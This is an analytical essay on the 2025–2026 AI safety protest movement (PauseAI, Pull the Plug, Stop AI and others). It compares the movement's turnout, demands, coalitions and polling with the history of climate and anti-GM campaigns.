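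This was still a small share of the people who had signed up in September. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of them marched, even if all the marchers had signed up. Filling in an online form takes a minute, and many of those people presumably live far from London. XR's launch in 2018 drew between 1,000 and 1,500 people, so the biggest British protest devoted to AI safety, after three years of organising, was at best about as large.

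On 5 December Pull the Plug led the March Against the Machines along the same route. Mills names XR as a co-organiser and puts turnout in the hundreds. Royle (2026) also reported hundreds in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, written for *Socialist Worker*, which supported the march and had no reason to play down its size. Marchers carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Police reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

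A coach had brought 35 people from north Devon, where a company wants to build a large data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor named Cheryl, was worried about water after a severe drought. The developer says its cooling system would not drain local supplies. Other speakers opposed a data centre planned for a former brewery in east London, in a borough short of housing. These protesters mainly objected to the data centres planned for their areas, which they could fight through the planning system regardless of what anyone believed about superintelligence.

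### What came from the climate movement

Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of XR, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. Irreplaceable's founders include several climate activists, along with leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions. The walkout's partners included the Sunrise Movement and two other environmental groups, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch. The climate campaign group Global Action Plan supported the February march and coordinated protests against British data centres the same weekend.

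Some of these organisers have brought methods from climate protest with them. A class walkout resembles a school strike. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people join a climate bloc, a trade union bloc or one of several others, much as the People's Climate March in 2014 brought together groups with different reasons for coming.

The clearest inheritance from climate protest is the citizens' assembly, which was XR's third demand. Pull the Plug wants assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how companies may develop AI. Making the decisions binding is meant to avoid what happened in Britain and France, where governments ignored or diluted much of what the non-binding climate assemblies proposed. It would also require Parliament to give up some of its power, a large concession to seek when ministers have not yet passed a general AI law.

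After the December march, Pull the Plug planned a public meeting, which it calls a "people's assembly", about the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. The group's *Let People Control AI* describes the citizens' assembly as Britain's first major one on the subject. Pull the Plug held a similar public meeting in February. People choose to attend these meetings, often straight from a protest, so their conclusions are weaker evidence of what the wider public would decide than those of an assembly chosen by lot.

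Irreplaceable prefers a different precedent, the rally for a nuclear freeze on 12 June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York. Its website says that afterwards "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Many historians think the freeze movement pushed President Ronald Reagan towards arms talks. But relations between the two governments got worse in the year after the rally, and they did not sign a treaty to scrap any nuclear missiles until December 1987. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted to cut spending on weapons. As with the climate marches, the order of events alone does not show what the rally achieved.

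### Demands, law-breaking and violence

PauseAI tries to keep its public message on catastrophic risk and a treaty. Its leaders use demonstrations to show politicians how many voters care, and its volunteers spend much of their time writing to legislators and meeting them. They avoid allying with people who are hostile to AI in general, which they think would make the cause look anti-technology. This focus is hard to maintain as the group grows. One founder of the Australian branch estimates that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

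Pull the Plug welcomes all grievances about AI. Its call for the December march listed surveillance, misinformation, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but did not mention extinction. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the long quarrel between those worried about extinction and those worried about present harms, and that campaigners did not have to choose. Irreplaceable takes a similar approach, combining the researchers' warnings about extinction with complaints about jobs, surveillance and the climate. It wants an immediate freeze and laws from Congress to govern what happens next.

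Broad alliances can draw more supporters, since more people are angry about at least one of these issues than about any single one. They also make success harder to define. A law that protected illustrators' copyright and required data centres to use less water might satisfy half the marchers in London but do nothing about loss of control. A strict international pause on training new models would not protect illustrators from the models that already exist.

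Miller argues that a pause is easier to ask for than climate action because it doesn't require anyone to stop using energy. People could keep using today's AI during a pause, but investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres because they expect better models, and they would have good reason to resist.

The groups that organised the big marches of 2026 have generally stayed within the law, apart from holding up some traffic. Pull the Plug describes itself as non-violent, though with an XR co-founder in charge it may yet turn to civil disobedience. Stop AI, a smaller American group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, already has. Its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where police have arrested several of them. Reichstadter, the hunger striker, co-founded Stop AI. Trazzi later organised a separate group, Stop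 the AI Race, which asks companies to promise to pause if their competitors do. It was a partner in the October walkout.

Violence has come from individuals. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. The group said he had broken with its commitment to non-violence and was no longer a member. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The man police arrested had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. PauseAI's rules now require it to disown anyone who advocates violence and refuse alliances with them. Opponents can still link such attacks to peaceful protesters, as British ministers linked Labour to Just Stop Oil, and an attack on a person's home damages a movement far more than throwing soup at a painting does.

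### Official responses

No government has yet adopted a national AI law or policy that anyone can confidently attribute to street protest. Several apparent responses came before the protests. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, five days before Coxon resigned and nearly seven weeks before the walkout. Amodei and Altman published their warnings before the Downing Street protest, and the White House accord came before the walkout. Fear of public anger may have influenced the companies and the White House in September, but the researchers' warnings had caused most of that anger.

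In Britain, Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state and the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference in Brighton on 15 September that the government had to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI. Foot dates the Downing Street protest to the same day, but Haigh evidently meant researchers, not protesters. A parliamentary committee on human rights has also called for an AI law and an independent regulator. Anadolu mentions this in its report on the November march but does not suggest that marchers prompted it.

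The hunger strikers have a somewhat better claim. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. This was close to the statement Trazzi had sought with his hunger strike. But the answer did not commit DeepMind to anything, and Hassabis might have given it without the strike, since he had long spoken in favour of caution.

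PauseAI's best case also concerns DeepMind, and it combined protest with insider advocacy. After the demonstration over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the British branch got 60 politicians to sign an open letter to Hassabis. Press coverage of the letter revealed that Google had not let the AI Security Institute test that model before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned this anyway, and nobody outside the company can say whether the letter mattered more than the protest, which drew a few dozen people.

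Protest has had its most tangible results against individual data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted about $98 billion worth of projects that opponents helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. Some of those projects will go ahead later or move elsewhere. Most of the opponents were residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and their councillors would need their votes at the next election.

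## Will AI safety follow the climate sequence?

If AI safety repeated the history of climate advocacy, five things would happen in order. First, expert reports would win campaigners access to governments. Governments would then respond with non-binding promises. Campaigners would lose patience and turn to mass protest. The protests would get a lot of attention. Finally, the issue would divide voters by party, and a hostile government would undo much of what the campaigners had won.

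The last step poorly describes what happened to climate policy. American legislators were already far apart on climate by 2010, eight years before the first school strike, and in Europe the cost of particular policies did more damage than road blockades. Climate history better supports the claim that an issue polarises when policies become expensive and party leaders take sides. If that is right, AI safety may become polarised even if campaigners avoid street protests to prevent it.

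### Order and pace

The school strikes began thirty years after the creation of the IPCC. In AI safety, protests began before there was a comparable expert panel. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, a year before even the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the protesters cannot have been reacting to such a panel's failure.

Governments have also imposed binding rules on AI companies sooner than the prediction implies. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect less than two years after the Bletchley summit, while Kyoto's targets took effect 17 years after governments created the IPCC. The United States fits the prediction better, since President Biden's order on safety tests lasted only 15 months.

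Three years after the IPCC began, climate protests hardly existed, so AI protests are well ahead by that measure. But they have grown far more slowly than the later climate groups did. XR drew at least 1,000 people to its launch and thousands more six months later, and Greta Thunberg's one-person strike grew to millions of people in 13 months. PauseAI's British branch took three years to grow from two people to a crowd of at most 1,000. XR and Thunberg, however, were recruiting from a public that had been hearing about global warming for decades.

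*One year of PauseAI UK* imagines the group's protests doubling every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister opens talks on a global pause. PauseAI (2026) counted just over 300 marchers on 28 February. At that rate, the march would reach about 710 people by 21 November, close to the group's probable turnout that day, but would not reach a million until the end of 2032. A commenter on the post mentioned a forecast that AI will outperform the best human experts by about February 2029, when the march would have only about 10,600 people.

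Two marches are not enough to establish a trend, especially since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic between them. Attendance counts are also unreliable. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer wrote of marching with "thousands" in February, although the organisers claimed no more than 500.

In San Francisco, where AI researchers live, growth in protest turnout is hard to see. A rally in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Another on 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned, drew about two dozen, according to Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI in the United States, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

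### Expert agreement and visible harm

Agreement among climate scientists helped persuade governments in 1992 and later gave the school strikers their main demand. AI researchers agree much less. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or higher. Most of those invited did not reply, and opinions may have changed in the three years since.

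These answers resemble those of climate scientists in the early 1990s, who were only moderately certain of significant warming but mostly thought governments had enough evidence to act. AI protesters can cite the many experts who consider the risk unacceptable, but the science isn't settled yet, so a repeat of the 2019 strikes is less likely.

Hot summers helped climate campaigners in 1988 and 2018 because the heat was an example of what they were warning about. The AI harms that people can see are mostly different from the ones that safety researchers fear. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner who has been studying AI, cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about lost jobs and 27% worried about AI escaping human control, which ranked last. Yet 63% of Americans said in a Politico poll in September that there was a real possibility AI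 could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). People can evidently think a catastrophe is possible without it being their main worry. Visible harm makes large AI protests more likely, but it also reduces the chance that they will be about extinction.

### Time, companies and costs

After failing at Copenhagen, climate campaigners had six years to prepare for Paris. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that 20 years passed between the founding of the abolitionists' committee and the law against the slave trade, and about 30 more before slavery itself ended. Shortage of time pushes people to protest earlier, but if Coxon is right about the danger, AI campaigners may get only one attempt.

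AI safety's biggest advantage over climate policy is that it has few companies to regulate. Climate policy has to change what billions of people burn, but *Notes from the other existential risk* counts only a handful of leading AI developers and one or two dozen important countries. A rule for five companies would not require households to replace equipment such as boilers. It may also make mass protest less necessary, because a few regulators could in principle enforce it. This advantage will shrink, though. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as more developers learn to build them.

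Voters turned against climate policy when its costs fell on identifiable people, such as the owners of banned diesel cars in Milan. Investors and the companies they own would be the first to lose money from a pause in AI development. A revolt like the European farmers' protests is therefore less likely than heavy lobbying, which has already begun. Ordinary people would lose benefits they don't have yet, such as new medicines. That is still a serious loss, and the essay notes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer.

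So far, people who use AI are not defending it against regulation. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, surveyed 2,980 Americans in October. Of those who use AI every day, 73% said the government was doing too little to regulate it, compared with 76% of all respondents. But the question did not mention any downside for users. Those who have to give up a favourite tool, or pay twice as much for it, may answer differently.

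### Developers who warn, and countries that compete

Unlike the fossil fuel companies, the leading AI developers have warned of the danger themselves. A warning is more credible from someone who profits from ignoring it, but it leaves campaigners unsure who their opponents are. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* said that two of the biggest safety teams worked inside the two biggest AI developers. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people very worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

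Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, thinks some people in AI safety still see certain companies as the "good guys". Climate campaigners faced an openly hostile industry, so they had little reason to stay on good terms with it. AI companies offer safety researchers jobs, computing power and a chance to be heard, which keeps many of them away from protests. But when a researcher publicly quits one of these companies, the news can help campaigners more than years of leafleting.

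AI safety faces much the same rivalry between states as climate policy did at Kyoto, where China's lack of a target gave American senators a reason to reject the whole agreement. Politico's respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce the danger from AI, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead of China. Military fears make this rivalry harder to settle, because a country that pauses AI alone may fear losing a war, whereas it may lose only some steelworks by cutting emissions alone.

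*Notes from the other existential risk* says climate campaigners were mostly wrong about China, which obstructed them at Copenhagen and now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. That is a good reason not to assume China will refuse every agreement on AI. But China had an interest in clearing its smog and selling panels, and it would need a comparable interest in slowing down AI.

### Are the parties dividing?

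Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that American voters of both parties want more regulation of AI. Another poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters in mid-September about their priorities and about the president.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% |
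| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Government does too little to regulate data centres | 88% | 69% |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |
| *Trump and AI* | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% |
| *Trump and AI* | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% |

Republican and Democratic voters differ by 7 to 19 points on what they want, and by 68 points on how Trump is doing. That could be how polarisation starts. Research on climate opinion found that politicians' statements affected public concern more than the economy did, so Republican voters might well change their minds about regulation if Trump campaigned against it. 42% of them were undecided about his record.

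Neither party has a lasting advantage on AI yet. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* showed a significant advantage for Democrats. Climate was in a similar position around 1990, shortly before a Republican president signed the UN climate treaty.

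Support for regulation is also fairly shallow. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But Navigator Research found that Americans still rank AI below inflation and the economy. Most voters had no firm view on cap and trade either, until opponents advertised its supposed cost.

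### For and against a mass movement

Social Change Lab, the British group that polled people around the time of Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade, wants a broad movement. In *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) argue that advocacy has been too slow and too dependent on experts, and that social movements may suit a technology that changes fast and unpredictably. They think the public already wants caution and that a movement could make companies and politicians act on it.

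Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. In mid-2025 AI safety had little of any of them. Since then, Coxon's resignation has been a modest trigger, and the White House has become more open to safety measures, but no leader has yet played the role Thunberg did in the climate movement. The list is easier to apply after a movement has succeeded than before, because almost any campaign has some grievances and some resources.

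Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, made the opposite case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Leicht argues that a movement's supporters commit to a simple demand and tend to see any change to it as betrayal, while useful AI policies go out of date quickly. A movement that had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. AI safety also lacks a public measure of success, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying.

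He expects that people who join because they dislike technology companies or fear for their jobs will gradually decide what the movement asks for. Politicians could then satisfy them with laws that do nothing about dangerous AI.

Leicht also thinks a movement would damage the credibility of both AI safety's public support and its expert groups. He credits public support that politicians believed was genuine with helping to defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in the Senate. Populist Republicans such as Steve Bannon led the opposition. If wealthy funders had visibly organised the people who called to oppose the ban, its supporters could have dismissed them as astroturf. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two groups as clearly separate, but AI safety's protesters and policy institutes often share funders, and few voters could tell them apart.

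Evidence since then supports some of this. The 2026 marches attracted many people with other grievances, as he expected, but there is less sign of the damage he feared. Navigator Research found support for regulation six points higher in October 2026 than in December 2025, despite several protests and a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in between. Protest may not have caused the rise, but it evidently did not put many people off regulation. It is harder to know what politicians privately think of the expert groups.

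Leicht's best argument is that AI safety lacks a measure of progress, which is a real difference from climate. Bill McKibben could build a campaign on 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and anyone could look up the current figure. PauseAI can answer that its demand for an international pause is simple and would not go out of date, as a threshold based on GPT-4 did. But even if governments signed a treaty, supporters would still argue about whether it had made the world safer.

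### Is it too early to copy climate protest?

A different objection comes from Matrice, a commenter on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Matrice accuses PauseAI of imitating climate protest without the scientific consensus that made it persuasive, and compares this to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. Matrice argues that bystanders would see someone blockading an office over extinction as a caricature, and that if no catastrophe came, the campaigners would lose the credibility they needed to warn of a later danger.

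Other commenters replied that the right comparison was the late 1980s, when James Hansen testified to Congress. The AI Impacts survey makes that date much more reasonable than Matrice's. One also argued that people create consensus partly by acting as if the issue matters and by opposing industry's attempts to obscure it. That is only partly true of climate. Scientists became more confident because of better models and another decade of temperature records, which protests could not have provided.

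The claim about bystanders has since become weaker, because 63% of Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. The point about credibility still applies to campaigners who predict when the danger will arrive.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Some people who want AI protests to succeed prefer another model, the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, which won without a scientific consensus or crowds of tens of thousands. In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what the technology was. In 1996 the first GM crops arrived from America just as Britain was dealing with mad cow disease, and a year later scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Both made people suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing, though neither had anything to do with GM food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from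 46% to 65% in France.

Small groups of activists blocked ships, destroyed test fields of genetically modified (GM) crops and dressed up as superheroes, and newspapers covered them eagerly. Several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the big supermarkets followed within about a year. In June 1999 five EU governments refused to approve any more GM crops, which stopped new approvals for several years. By 2018 European farmers were growing about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

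This history is a counterexample to Matrice's claim that protest needs a scientific consensus. It is also a little uncomfortable for AI campaigners. Major scientific bodies have since concluded that approved GM foods are as safe as other food, so a campaign can evidently win even if it is wrong about the danger.

The conditions that helped the GM campaign are mostly missing for AI. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM tomatoes, so supermarkets lost little by dropping them. Many people like using AI, and they get it directly from the developer rather than through a shop. A boycott would also do little to AI companies, because investors fund them for what they might earn in ten years. In the late 1990s, Green parties sat in several European governments, and any national government could obstruct GM approvals, whereas the EU now sets the rules for general-purpose AI centrally.

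Europe could also reject GM crops whether or not Americans grew them, but a European pause in AI would not protect Europeans from a dangerous system built in California.

Local planning decisions are the closest thing AI campaigners have to the supermarkets in the campaign against GM food. A council can refuse a data centre without Washington's agreement, and residents have already blocked or delayed many of them. US state laws are the next closest parallel. Companies facing different GM rules in each European country eventually supported common rules, which turned out to be strict. Differing state laws could likewise push AI companies to ask for a federal law, but the companies are already lobbying for a weak one that would override state laws.

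### Data centres, jobs and extinction

Residents and workers are much easier to recruit than people worried about superintelligence, so the main practical dispute is whether AI safety advocates should ally with them. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other constituencies. McCoy expects Congress to write some kind of AI law and thinks whoever has organised will shape it. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, wants safety advocates to run "full speed ahead" towards parents and the neighbours of data centres. *We are fighting a shared battle* adds that the same few companies cause both the present harms and the future danger. Theda Skocpol gave climate campaigners similar advice after 2010, urging them to build lasting alliances with unions and churches.

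The sceptics doubt that the partners would want the same laws. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects that people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm an alliance, and mentions the argument over data centres' water use. Matrice gives the example of artists, who want limits on image generators that hardly anyone considers a threat to humanity. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* accepts that campaigners need politics to get treaties and regulations, but warns that opinions on immigration or the Middle East damage their credibility with people who might otherwise agree.

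Some of the intended partners are reluctant too. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wants people concerned with AI's present harms to resist the "AI safety" label. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen fears that the label would lead to a bureaucracy of technical audits that leaves the companies free to keep collecting everyone's data.

Suppose a state senator wants to please 5,000 people who marched against AI: 3,000 over a planned data centre, 1,500 over jobs and 500 over the risk of extinction. The senator can sponsor a moratorium on data centres in the state, or a law letting inspectors stop the training of a dangerous model. The moratorium would please six times as many marchers, but companies could build across the state border instead. But without the 4,500 who marched over data centres and jobs, the senator might not have thought about AI at all,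 and 500 people are too few to get the inspection law passed.

A coalition is therefore most useful to AI safety if its members agree on a demand before they march. PauseAI US takes this approach, welcoming people with any grievance who accept its proposal for a pause. The People's Climate March of 2014, by contrast, made no specific demand. A shared demand will make the crowds smaller, but it could still appeal to several groups. For example, a rule that companies must prove a new model is safe before training a larger one would reduce the need for data centres as well as the danger from AI.

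Leicht's alternative is separate organisations with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked against sexual images of children. Each speaks credibly for its members, and a mistake by one would do little damage to the safety institutes. This approach would win specific laws more reliably than a march. But extinction is not the special concern of any narrow constituency, so someone would still have to campaign to prevent it.

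### Patient or urgent?

People in AI safety who agree about all of this may still choose different strategies, because they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Slow institution-building produced some of the climate movement's most durable gains. Britain's Climate Change Committee, for example, had existed for a decade when protesters helped speed its net-zero target into law. But if the danger from AI arrives in three years, an institution that needs ten to become influential will be too late to help.

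Suppose, with invented numbers, that patient work has no chance of producing an adequate law within three years but a 40% chance over twenty. Urgent campaigning has a 10% chance within three years, but annoys enough people to cut the long-run chance to 30%. For someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of becoming dangerous within three years, patient work succeeds 28% of the time (0.7 × 40%) and urgent campaigning 24% (0.3 × 10% plus 0.7 × 30%). At 50% the two are equal, and above that urgent campaigning is better. The choice depends as much on how far campaigning lowers the long-run chance as on when the danger comes. If campaigning did not lower it, campaigning would be better at any probability above zero.

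Climate evidence suggests that peaceful marches do little lasting damage and that blocking ordinary drivers is riskier. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have good reason to march, but less reason to block roads. They should also want laws drafted in advance, because sudden public anger is wasted if no minister has a bill to pass. *Notes from the other existential risk* makes a similar point, citing the philosopher Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and workable ideas at the same time. The essay contends that AI policy has plenty of ideas but lacks a movement.

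Many of the ideas are not ready to use, though. The UN's panel described a lack of reliable control methods, so a law requiring companies to prove their models safe might amount to a ban. Campaigners for a pause may welcome that, but ministers would want to know about this effect before passing the law.

### Signs to watch for

Several things that anyone can observe would show whether AI safety is following the climate sequence.

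- **Crowds.** If PauseAI's marches keep doubling every seven months, one in London in late November 2027 should draw about 2,400 people. A crowd of 100,000 in any city before then would look like 2019. Marches that still drew fewer than 1,000 would suggest that the September surge had faded.
- **The gap between voters.** Democrats are 18 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government does too little to regulate AI. A gap of 40 points on the same question would confirm the prediction of polarisation. If it opened while protests were still tiny, protest could not be the main cause.
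- **Votes in Congress.** The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop the ban on state AI laws. A vote on a federal safety law that split almost entirely by party would be a much worse sign than a widening gap in the polls, because legislators' votes divided long before most climate voters did.
- **Binding limits.** If the United States or Britain passes an enforceable limit on training dangerous models before any large march, the prediction will have failed at its most important step. If the EU weakens its rules for general-purpose models, or the companies' promises to the White House lapse, the prediction will look better.
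- **The contents of new laws.** Leicht will have been right about capture if large protests lead to laws on data centres, copyright and children but to nothing on loss of control.
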